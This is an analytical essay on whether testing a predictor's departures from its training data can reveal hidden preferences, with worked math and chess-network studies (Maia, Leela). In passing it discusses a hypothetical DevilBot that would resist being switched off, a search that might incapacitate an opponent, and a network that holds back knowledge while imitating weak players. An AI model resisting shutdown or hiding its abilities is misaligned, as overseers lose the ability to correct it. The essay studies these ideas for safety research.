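# Purposeful behavior that matches the training data: when a test for preferences in predictors misses them

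## How can departures from training data count as evidence of preference?

A predictor is a model that assigns probabilities to what comes next in its data. The best-known predictors are large language models, which start out by learning to guess the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. AI safety researchers want to know whether such a model has preferences, meaning that it favors some outcomes over others and shapes its outputs accordingly, because a model with goals of its own might work against the people who run it. One possible test is to compare the model's outputs with its training data. If the outputs differ from the data in the same direction across many settings, the pattern looks like evidence of a preference. Some purposeful behavior could match the data, however, so a match wouldn't rule out a preference, even though it seems to leave nothing for one to explain.

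### Prediction training

A context x, such as the opening of a story, has many possible continuations y. The data distribution, p(y|x), gives the probability that the source of the training data (for a language model, mostly people writing) continues x with y. The model assigns its own probabilities, q(y|x). In training, a program gives the model a context and computes the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the continuation that really came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0 if the model gave that continuation probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

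The average penalty in a context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the data. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, because log t is never larger than t − 1. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the data distribution. If a continuation follows in 20% of cases, a model that gives it a probability of 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.500 nats, while one that gives it 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.526. Real models only come near the minimum, and Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, call a model that reaches it everywhere an ideal estimator.

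Training pushes every prediction toward p. As *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* points out, this kind of training checks each output against a known answer immediately, rather than waiting for the end of an episode. That leaves little room for a habit that makes predictions less accurate now to serve a distant goal.

The text a predictor produces can still express goals, because a model that predicts human writing has to predict people who want things. Given the start of a landlord's letter about unpaid rent, it will continue with demands. If the sender is the tenant instead, it will ask for more time. The landlord and the tenant are characters, meaning authors or speakers whose behavior the predictor reproduces in a given context (some writers say "simulacra"). The predictor produces both letters, and the letters alone give no more reason to think it wants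 the rent paid than to think it wants the rent forgiven.

### The criterion

The departure criterion holds that a predictor has a preference only if its outputs depart from the data distribution in a consistent direction across contexts. It seems to have no canonical statement in the literature, and any exact version of it is a reconstruction. The nearest published step appears in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer porby for a contest on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The essay imagines an idealized predictor with no systematic deviations from well-calibrated predictions. Any behavior in the service of a goal beyond the current prediction, porby argues, would have to appear as a bias in some output distribution, and the idealized predictor has no such bias. The essay gives neither a formula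 nor a definition of preference. But the step is easy to turn into a test, with an argument behind it:

1. A goal beyond the prediction at hand changes a model's outputs somewhere, or else it is idle.
2. Without such a goal, a well-trained predictor's outputs would match the data distribution.
3. So a predictor with a working goal of this kind departs from the data distribution somewhere.

If it rains on 20% of days of a certain kind, but a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on such days in every town and season, we might suspect that something besides the weather is influencing his forecasts. If he gives a 20% chance, his forecasts don't show whether he likes rain. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes generative models as modeling how likely various worlds are, rather than operating on preferences as agents do.

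A perfect predictor does have a utility function in a limited sense. *one path to coherence conditionalization*, also by porby, observes that the predictor's behavior maximizes a function, but one that ranks only the model's own outputs given its inputs. This function gives no weight to whether the people in the text gain or lose money. The criterion is meant to detect preferences about what the outputs say or bring about instead.

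Porby is describing an ideal here, and explicitly does not claim that training reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists several things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, and an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy. Low loss on ordinary text does not show which of these a model is. The criterion is meant to work without an answer to that question, since it depends only on outputs.

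### The criterion as a formula

Suppose that a model starts from the data distribution and tilts it toward outputs that score well on some function u:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(βu(y)) / Z(x)

Here u(y) is how much the model favors output y, β is how strongly that preference affects the probabilities, and Z(x) makes the probabilities in context x add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this exponential form is the unique maximizer of the average value of u minus a penalty of (1/β)·KL(q‖p) for leaving p. A system that wanted high u but was penalized for every departure from the data would therefore end up with this distribution. The proof uses the same fact about KL divergence that makes log loss lowest at q = p.

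Take logarithms and the formula runs backwards:

log [q(y|x) / p(y|x)] = βu(y) − log Z(x)

A tester can in principle measure the left side. The right side is the preference u, scaled by β, plus a term that is the same for every output in that context. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the same inversion for the reward behind a tuned model and credits it to direct preference optimization, a 2023 method for training models on human preferences. The inversion recovers u up to an additive constant. It also leaves the scale of u undetermined, because doubling u and halving β does not change q. The tester therefore learns only how far the model favors one output over another, in nats.

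If q = p, the log ratio is zero for every output, so βu must be constant. This can happen because u is constant, meaning the model ranks no output above another. It can also happen because β is zero, in which case, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, the optimum is the reference distribution regardless of the reward. The criterion treats a preference that doesn't affect the outputs as no preference, which seems fair.

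Within a single context, however, the formula fits any q that gives nonzero probability to the same outputs as p, because we can define u as the log ratio and the equation holds automatically. A preference inferred from one context therefore only redescribes the departure. The claim has content because u depends only on the output, as u(y), and not also on the context, as u(x, y), so one ranking of outputs has to account for what the model does in many different contexts.

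### A theme that turns up too often

Suppose that 20% of the short stories in a model's training data are about the sea. A tester asks the model for short stories without specifying a subject, and 30% of the stories it writes are about the sea. The log-odds of a sea story, log[p/(1 − p)], are −1.386 in the data and −0.847 in the outputs. This is an increase of about 0.54 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Under the formula, the model favors sea stories over others by βu = 0.54.

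An excess of sea stories in a small batch is not useful evidence of a preference. If 20% of the stories in the training data are sea stories, a model that matched the data exactly would still produce six or more in a batch of twenty about one time in five. In a batch of 1,000, 300 sea stories would be nearly eight standard deviations above the expected 200, too many for chance to be a serious explanation. But the tester would still have results from only one context, and the model may simply have learned the frequencies of story subjects badly.

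The shift would count as evidence of a preference if it also appeared in unrelated contexts. If the 0.54 nats reflect a general pull toward the sea, the model should mention the sea about 8% of the time where the data mention it 5% of the time, and about 63% of the time where the data mention it 50% of the time. The criterion requires only the direction of the shift to be constant, not its size, so holiday advice, metaphors in essays and invented place names should all favor the sea more than the data do. If stories shift toward the sea and holiday advice shifts inland, no single u fits both.

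This requirement matters because language models depart from the right probabilities in ways that nobody would call a preference. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* compares a model's probabilities with those calculated from numbers that the prompt attaches to two options, such as white and purple. The baseline is therefore a calculated ideal, not the frequencies in the training text. When the prompt listed purple before white, one model put nearly 100% of its probability on purple in every case. When white came first, the same model picked the option with the higher number 99 times out of 100. A tester who used only the purple-first prompts would have recorded an overwhelming preference for purple, which disappears when the order is swapped.

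Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before a program draws an output from them, gives a more systematic case. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* shows that changing the temperature is equivalent to adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward, so a low temperature acts like a preference for likely outputs. In a two-way choice, raising each probability to the power 1.5 and rescaling takes a 20% theme down to 11% and an 80% theme up to 89%. The same theme can therefore become less likely in one context and more likely in another, and again no ranking of themes explains both changes.

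A departure that recurs across contexts is not enough to show a preference either. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model corrected for this would depart from its training text toward yellow in recipes, children's books and shopping lists alike, but it would be odd to say that it prefers yellow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same log ratio as a reward and interprets it as a correction, positive for outputs that the reference distribution underweights relative to the true target. The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish a preference from a correction. This is why the criterion says "only if". On this view, a consistent departure is necessary for a preference, but further evidence would be needed to show that a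 given departure reflects one.

### Which distribution the outputs should match

"Matches the data" can mean several things, and Wagner and Abend show how easily researchers confuse them. Their example is a coin that lands heads more than half the time. Suppose the rate is 70%. A model that completes the sentence "the coin landed on" may reproduce how often people write "heads", which need not be 70%. A model that estimates how the coin behaves should answer 70%. A model that has to guess an unseen toss as accurately as possible should say heads every time, because it would then be right in 70% of cases, compared with 58% if it guessed heads 70% of the time. Wagner and Abend call this guessing task response prediction, and they use distribution estimation for the task of reproducing probabilities.

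A good guesser therefore departs from the frequencies about as far as possible, even though it has no preference for heads. The departure criterion makes sense only for distribution estimation, and the relevant distribution is that of the source text in the same context. Wagner and Abend compare the bare phrase "The keys to the cabinet" with a question that asks which word is most likely to come next. After the bare phrase, the model's probability for "are" should be near its frequency in the training data. After the question, it should be near 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. Anyone who took the frequencies from the phrase and the outputs from the question would find a large departure where there may be none. People who answer such questions also give their best guess, so a faithful predictor of their answers would be just as lopsided.

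Departures from training data are even harder to interpret in deployed models, because prediction is only the first stage of their training. Developers then train them on examples of helpful answers, and after that on a reward derived from human judgments, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. By 2026, they were also using extensive reinforcement learning in coding environments, where the model is rewarded for results. These stages are meant to make the model depart from the original data, but some departures were unintended. Porby notes that fine-tuning hurt the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a standard test of knowledge, and rightly adds that this does not confirm goal-seeking.

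In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) used a departure measure to isolate the shifts that preference training causes, such as the overuse of "delve" and "furthermore". Across six model families, they compared human text, base models (which have had prediction training only) and instruction-tuned versions. If the tuned model overuses a word and the base model does not, the overuse comes from the later training. Ming and colleagues do speak of a model's "preference" here, but a vocabulary habit that human raters happened to reward is very different from a goal.

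Other evidence is harder to attribute to the raters. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that language models have strong and stable preferences over how to spend their time, many with no obvious origin in what developers meant to train. For instance, the models preferred abstract reflection to troubleshooting, although many had been heavily optimized for coding. The study did not compare the models' choices with a data distribution, so it does not bear directly on the criterion. But it suggests that departures are everywhere in deployed models, and that the open question is which of them amount to preferences. The criterion therefore applies most cleanly to base models, unless a tester picks a baseline other than the training data.

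### When the test finds nothing

By this criterion, a base model that matches its training data has no preference. A false negative is a case where a preference is present but the test misses it, and there are two places to look for such cases.

One possible false negative is an imitator, a predictor whose outputs somebody uses as actions and whose outputs match what the people in its training data would have done. Suppose those people are salesmen, whose words aim at a sale. The imitator's words have the same probabilities as theirs in every context, so the log ratio between the two is always zero and the test detects no preference. This is a false negative only if the imitator itself aims at a sale, and Porby's essay implies that a model does not share the aims visible in its output.

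The other is the self-confirming prediction, which equals the probability of the outcome once the prediction has been made. If a forecast affects what it forecasts, several different forecasts may each be accurate, and a model could choose among them for its own reasons without ever being wrong. Porby's idealization excludes this by assuming there are no predictions that would let the predictor choose its output from several equally valid distributions.

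Both cases cast doubt on the argument's assumption that a predictor without a goal would match the data distribution while a predictor with one would not. The salesmen's purpose is already in the data, and in the case of the self-confirming forecast, there is no single distribution to match until the model makes its prediction.

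## Can an exact imitator of people act for a purpose?

Suppose people repeatedly choose among three actions with utilities 2, 1 and 0. They take each action with probability proportional to exp(utility), a common model of imperfect choice with the same form as the tilted distribution above. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so people take the best action 66.5% of the time, the middle one 24.5% and the worst 9.0%. Their average utility is 2 × 0.665 + 1 × 0.245, or about 1.575.

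An imitator that matches these choices exactly does not depart from them, so the departure criterion detects no preference. But when each action is scored by its value to the people, the imitator earns 1.575 on average, compared with 1.0 for random choice.

### A baseline that already contains goals

The preference reappears if a tester compares the imitator with random choice instead of with people:

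| Action | Utility | People | Imitator | Log ratio to people | Log ratio to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0 | +0.69 |
| Middle | 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0 | −0.31 |
| Worst | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0 | −1.31 |

The last column falls by exactly 1 from row to row, as the utilities do. Adding 1.31 to each entry gives 2, 1 and 0. This inversion differs from the previous one only in the distribution in the denominator, and it again recovers the utilities only up to a constant.

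A simple identity connects the two comparisons. If r stands for random choice, then for every action

log(q/p) = log(q/r) − log(p/r)

So the model's departure from the data equals its departure from random choice minus the people's. If the model favors the same actions as the people, and just as strongly, the difference is zero, however strong the preference is. The criterion therefore measures preference relative to a baseline, and a baseline of human behavior already reflects the people's goals.

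The subtraction makes a model that is indifferent to the outcome and picks at random appear to favor bad actions. Compared with people, its log ratios are −0.69 for the best action, +0.31 for the middle one and +1.31 for the worst. A defender of the criterion can fairly reply that such a model is just badly trained, and that a departure alone was never meant to prove a preference, but that reply doesn't help with the imitator.

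Random choice is not a neutral baseline either, because it depends on how the tester lists the options. If the tester lists the worst action as two variants, and people choose each 4.5% of the time, random choice gives each of the four options 25% and earns only 0.75. The inferred gap between the best action and either variant then grows from 2 to 2.69. For written text, random choice might mean random letters. Any model that can spell would be very far from that baseline, mostly because of what it has learned about English. Using random choice as the baseline recovers the utilities in the example only because the three actions differ in nothing but their utility.

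Researchers pick a baseline to suit their question. *Matilda* (2026), a study of human-like chess programs, starts from a network that predicts the moves of typical players at each level. It then models strong play and the habits of individual players as deviations from that prediction. A player with perfectly typical habits would show no deviation, though he presumably wants to win as much as anyone.

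### What exact imitation requires inside the model

A table of three probabilities, 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, is enough to imitate the people in the example. It contains nothing about what the actions are worth or why anyone would choose them. If the values of the best and worst actions were swapped, people who knew of the swap would change their choices. The table's probabilities would stay the same, so its choices would be worth about 0.425 on average, less than random choices.

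This failure would count against the table only if such swaps occurred in the data. Matching the data only requires matching it in the contexts it contains, so a table can match perfectly if there are few of them. As the number of contexts grows, a table quickly becomes unworkable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked with about a billion human chess games and found that most positions between roughly move 16 and the endgame occurred only once. A table of those games would hold a single recorded move for such a position and none for a new one.

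A chess predictor therefore has to generalize, and it could do so in at least two ways. It could learn habits, which are responses to patterns on the current board. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network could learn to favor such moves from their shape alone. Or it could search, working out what would follow from a move before choosing it. Both could produce moves that tend to win, but only search involves choosing a move for its consequences.

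The training objective doesn't settle which of these a network learns. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point by comparing language models with people. At the level where a model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of what he will sense next, but few would conclude from this that people never plan.

### Predicting someone can be harder than being that person

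Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that an imitator can need more ability than the people it imitates. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the answer first. A predictor that sees 8,633 has to find the factors. This is easy for small numbers but far beyond any known method for large ones, although multiplying the primes remains trivial. Re-enacting the writer's steps wouldn't help, because the writer started from the factors.

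Much ordinary text has a milder form of the same asymmetry. Researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what they observed, while a language model has to predict it. People also spend hours on a text that the model has to predict one piece at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each piece. Yudkowsky's most relevant example is human error. A person can make a mistake without understanding it, but someone who predicts the mistake has to know what that person tends to get wrong. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows a man well enough to play him, including his errors. Playing him would not make her as error-prone as he is.

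He concludes that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and calls this a mathematical truth. Commenters on the essay objected that this compares perfect prediction with ordinary performance at being human, and that people don't do the things they attempt perfectly either. A critical review of the essay accepts a weaker claim, that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. Another commenter reads the argument as about incentives: the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. Both of these claims seem right, but they do not show that any real model gets that far. A model that cannot factor a large number can spread its probability over plausible primes, and its average loss will barely rise if pages that require factoring are rare.

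The weaker claim is enough for an exact imitator. If the data contain puzzles that were easy to write but hard to solve, matching the data exactly requires solving them. This takes ability, but finding the factors of 8,633, for example, serves no goal beyond the prediction itself. Predicting purposeful people, however, may require working out what would serve their purpose. To predict a chess player's move, it might help to first find the winning move, as a player who wanted to win would do, and then estimate whether this player would see it.

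### How closely chess models match human players

Chess is a good place to look for such processes, because nearly everyone plays to win and the website Lichess publishes its players' games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of networks that learned to predict human moves, one for each band of player ratings. A rating measures playing strength, and the Lichess average at the time was 1525. The paper compares Maia with the engines Stockfish, which searches through possible continuations, and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself.

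The test used nine sets of about 500,000 positions from human games, sorted by the players' ratings, and counted how often each program chose the move the person had played. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the moves, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Maia's networks matched between 50.8% and 52.9% at the ratings where they did best. Versions of Stockfish weakened by limiting their search still matched strong players better than weak ones, so they did not play like weak humans.

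The engines depart from human play toward better moves, so under the departure criterion they could count as having a preference for winning. Maia departs less. Its moves also tend to win games, about as much as human moves do, but that tendency is already part of the human baseline.

Later networks trained on human games imitate the players more closely. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Maia-3 network matched 57.1% of human moves on a standard test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, matched 53.7%. The previous best was 55.9%, from Allie, a network with more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3.

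An exact imitator would not score 100%, so a match rate of 57% does not necessarily mean that a model is far from exact imitation. Even the best possible guess is often wrong in the coin example, and in the three-action example it is right only 66.5% of the time. Match rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how far a model is from the data distribution unless we know how varied the human choices are.

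But a better model can reveal that distance. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) gave its model information about the players' clocks, and the model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was critically short of time. Scrambling the clock information removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Maia-3, which was not trained on positions in time trouble. It still shows that a predictor without clock information cannot match how people play in a hurry, and that whether a model is an exact imitator depends on what its context includes.

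Maia's match rate rose by about 3 points when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it the preceding moves, and Monroe and colleagues also found a substantial gain from earlier board positions. The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few bookkeeping facts, such as whether a player may still castle, so the history presumably helps because it carries information about the player, such as a plan already under way or a weakness already shown. These results don't show which kind of information helps.

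Adding a search for good moves made the original Maia worse at prediction. Even a short tree search, in which a program explores possible continuations before choosing, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, probably because search finds moves that the people missed. Other uses of search have helped slightly. Allie did better with search than without it (55.9% against 55.7%), and Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that adapted tree search to predict human moves a little better. But a program that searched for the best move and always played it would be poor at imitating people who often miss it.

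### Playing better than the sources

If a network imitates players exactly, it should play about as well as they do. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data in every position. An exact imitator's probabilities are then the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward:

R(imitator) = (1/k) · [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)]

An average is never larger than its largest member, so the imitator cannot beat the best player. This argument assumes that all players contribute equally. If the context shows that a strong player is probably choosing the move, a good predictor will give more weight to strong players' habits. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it could then surpass every player.

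At a low temperature the limit disappears, because the network nearly always plays its most likely move. In the three-action example, the imitator would then always take the best action and earn 2, more than the people's 1.575. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players. Suppose each player plays the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. An exact imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it plays that move every time.

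To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on the text of human games from Lichess, without the board or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two both reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games, which they suggest left fewer individual errors for a majority vote to remove.

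Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues interpret the effect as the removal of errors, and do not claim to have evidence that the network finds moves a human expert could not.

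Maia shows a similar pattern. It plays the move it rates as most likely, which amounts to a temperature of zero. Maia's developers note in Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the level of its training games. They compare the version trained on players rated 1100 to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes average out. Lichess has shown a rating of 1459 for this version in blitz, a fast form of chess. But the pattern does not seem to hold at the top of the range, since Lichess has shown a blitz rating of only 1644 for the version trained on players rated 1900. Perhaps strong players' moves depend more on calculation that Maia does not reproduce, although a bot's rating also depends on who chooses to play it.

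These results are a problem for the departure criterion. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained network would not depart from its sources, and so would show no preference. At 0.001, the same network would depart from them toward better moves in many positions, which looks like a preference for winning, even though only the setting of the program that draws its moves has changed.

To avoid being misled, a tester could look at positions where most people fall into the same trap. If 60% of players fall into the trap and 40% find the best move, an exact imitator at a temperature near zero will fall into it every time. A system trying to win would avoid the trap if it could detect it.

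### Do the networks look ahead?

Researchers have also looked inside chess networks for signs of search. The strongest evidence comes from Leela, which did not learn from human games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes Leela's moves, without the search program that normally surrounds it. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were likely to need calculation.

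The main method was to run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copy the internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. A large change in the network's answer showed that the copied values mattered. The square where the player's next piece would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Copying its values at one layer reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the most influential had an average effect of 0.55.

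Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read that future move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used the same method on an untrained copy of the network. They had evidence of look-ahead along one line of play, but had not tested whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and reports that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and considers alternative lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

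This version of Leela learned by supervised training on the results of tree searches that an earlier version ran. It therefore imitates a searching program, and it seems to have learned some look-ahead of its own by matching that program's outputs. Imitating people who calculate could plausibly have a similar result. But human games record far less calculation and many more mistakes, so habits might explain a larger share of the moves.

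Look-ahead also doesn't always determine which move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors, its general expectations about which moves are good, can override its look-ahead. A tester who sees only the moves could therefore miss a calculation the network carried out.

The closest evidence from networks trained on human games concerns knowledge rather than look-ahead. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that takes the players' ratings as input and predicts how people at that level would move. In positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones, simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal values with about 96% accuracy. That accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting.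 The network still encoded the threat when it predicted the move of a weak player who would overlook it.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal values into moves. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves in positions not used for the retraining rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on internal values from the highest setting, the share was still 80.0% at the lowest. The information needed for better moves was therefore already present when the network imitated weak players, which looks like a modest version of Yudkowsky's actress.

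It doesn't show that imitating weak players requires such knowledge. Maia-2 used the same network to predict weak and strong players, and it may have learned the concepts to predict the strong ones. The retraining also didn't uncover a strong all-round player, since a layer trained for one concept generally did worse than the original in positions that depended on other concepts. Jiao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the network hides its ability deliberately.

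The 172 concepts all describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to later work. Their study therefore provides evidence of hidden knowledge in Maia-2, a human imitator, but doesn't test it for look-ahead. The evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela, which learned without human data. Finding look-ahead in Maia-2 would show that the network works out where a move leads, but it might do so only because the player it was predicting would have done the same.

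## Do the preferences belong to the predictor or to the people it imitates?

The departure criterion detects no preference in an exact imitator of a salesman, which is the right result if only the salesman wants the sale. Porby, whose essay suggested the criterion, argued at length in a 2023 *FAQ* on what porby calls goal agnosticism that the preference does not belong to the predictor.

### Conditional and unconditional preferences

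As porby defines it, a goal agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it, meaning preferences that appear whatever the context. It can still have conditional preferences, which appear only in contexts that call for them. For example, a predictor continuing a landlord's letter may demand rent, but this preference is conditional because the predictor will plead for more time if the letter comes from the tenant. The definition also requires a negligible chance that a random sample of the system's behavior is that of a dangerously capable agent that resists correction.

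The *FAQ* illustrates the idea with two imaginary machines, InertBot, which does nothing, and DevilBot, which produces whatever outputs lead to the worst outcomes. It then combines them into one system with a switch. The combined system has no unconditional preference about the world, because what it does depends on the switch. But it fails the safety clause, and if someone turns DevilBot on, it will probably stop them from turning it off again.

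Porby then treats a language model as a system with a much larger switch, and the text in the model's context sets it. The switch has perhaps 10^500 positions and only one of them is DevilBot, so a position chosen at random would almost certainly be a different one. This is a reason to expect a broad predictor to be harmless by default. It doesn't show that a model in the DevilBot position lacks DevilBot's preferences, and porby doesn't claim that it does.

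One objection is that any agent's preferences are conditional if we describe them in enough detail. A landlord, for example, wants this month's rent only if he owns the building and the tenant hasn't paid. The *FAQ* accepts that such a description always exists, so it sets a stricter requirement. A system is goal agnostic only if nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. The landlord fails this requirement because we can also describe him as simply wanting money.

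### The same chess moves from two systems

According to the *FAQ*, a goal agnostic system could beat people at chess, and it could be useful to describe the player it simulates as having preferences about the board. Porby contrasts this with a computer of unlimited power that searches for the actions that minimize its chance of losing to a human, with no other considerations. Both systems avoid losing, but a predictor trained on a wide range of data plays as a strong player would, within the ordinary limits of a game, while the search might find that the surest way not to lose is to incapacitate the opponent.

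Porby argues that even if both systems win, it matters whether the goal belongs to the predictor or to a simulated player, because two systems can look the same on one task and behave very differently on other inputs. Porby agrees that a perfect predictor with the same unlimited power could also produce the disastrous actions, but points out that somebody would have to condition it to do so, whereas the search works toward them as soon as it runs.

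This is a reasonable answer about safety, and a tester can partly check it by changing the context and seeing whether the preference disappears. On this answer, though, the two systems may be indistinguishable within the context. If a company runs a predictor as a salesman all year and never changes the context, the predictor will behave like a salesman the whole time.

### Predictors of one person or one task

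The *FAQ* says that a predictor trained to predict exactly what one particular human would do in all conditions would not be goal agnostic. Humans have unconditional preferences about the world, and a system that behaves just like one of them has the same preferences by the same test.

The departure criterion clearly gives a false negative here, because the predictor matches its data exactly but has unconditional preferences by porby's own account. The criterion tests whether a model differs from its sources, whereas goal agnosticism depends on whether a single set of goals fits the model's behavior across contexts. An exact imitator therefore passes both tests only if its sources want sufficiently different things.

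Porby's argument that broad predictors will be goal agnostic relies on such differences. A predictor of one chess player could easily share that player's goals. If the data also include a Go player, only preferences common to both players can be unconditional. As the data expand to include players of every game and skill level, then everything else people write, then computer programs and records of physical experiments, the set of shared preferences should shrink to nothing.

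When two sources in the training data conflict, training pushes the predictor to tie each preference to its source. The *FAQ* considers a predictor of ordinary chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose that, given the chance, players give away their queen 1% of the time in chess and 90% of the time in antichess, and that such chances arise equally often in both games. A model that ignored which game it was in would do best by predicting 45.5% in both, but its average loss would still be about 0.5 nats higher per decision than that of a model that distinguished them. This penalty is large enough that training would quickly make the preference for losing pieces conditional on the game.

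The chess imitator Maia is closer to the predictor of one person than to a language model. All of its contexts are chess positions, and nearly all of the players it learned from were trying to win, so nothing in its data would force a preference for winning to become conditional. Porby doubts that a predictor trained only on strong chess moves would become a chess maximizer, because it would still be imitating. That doubt is based on how the model learned its moves, and Maia's match with human play doesn't further support it.

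### Is behaving like an agent enough?

Some philosophers would say that a system has a goal if it reliably acts as though it does. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends a version of this view based on the intentional stance, a method of prediction in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his account, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behavior we can reliably predict this way. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it knows that it would lose its rook. Dennett regards this as a real but limited case of the method working.

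The view is trivial unless it requires that attributing beliefs and desires give us predictions we didn't already have. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This belief and desire correctly predict that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that and chose them to fit.

By that standard, the wish for rent belongs to the landlord in the text and not to the predictor as a whole. Assuming that the predictor wants the rent paid helps us predict how it will continue many different letters from landlords, but works badly for letters from tenants. Assuming that it continues each text as the author would works for both, although we still have to work out what each author wants. So the intentional stance supports porby's verdict on broad predictors. It also supports porby's verdict on the exact predictor of one human, because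 we would best predict that predictor's behavior by assuming it wants whatever the person wants.

The two views disagree about a predictor that stays in one context. The intentional stance doesn't require a desire to survive every change of circumstances, and it works as well for a predictor that acts as a salesman all year as it does for a human salesman. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a system may be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them. "It wants the sale" and "it plays someone who wants the sale" may be two such interpretations, at least until the context changes.

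### Block's lookup table

Also in 1981, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argued that no amount of observed behavior can settle whether a system is intelligent. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine then finds a listed conversation that begins with what a judge has typed so far and prints its next line. The machine's replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its answers is that of its programmers.

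Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, so that the machine imitates her. If she wanted her nephew to visit more often, the machine would urge him to visit, but it would be strange to conclude that the machine wanted to see him. This is probably the best argument that a negative test result is correct when behavior exactly matches the training data, because the imitation is perfect and the desire is plainly Aunt Bertha's.

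Block meant the machine as a counterexample about intelligence, but he thinks older arguments already show that behavior doesn't settle what someone desires. How a person acts on a desire depends on his beliefs and other desires. Someone who wants ice cream will reach for a cone only if he knows what it is and taking it doesn't conflict with something he wants more. The usual counterexample for pain is an actor who perfectly pretends to feel it. Likewise, a predictor might imitate the salesman perfectly without wanting to sell anything.

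A trained network, however, isn't a lookup table. Block compares his machine to a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters chose them. A network that predicts human chess moves often faces positions for which it has no recorded move to relay. Block also says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it.

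The skill in an imitator's moves could be its own even if the goal is not. A lawyer, for example, can think of original arguments that serve his client's goal without sharing that goal. The comparison is imperfect because the lawyer presumably wants his fee, while a predictor might want nothing at all.

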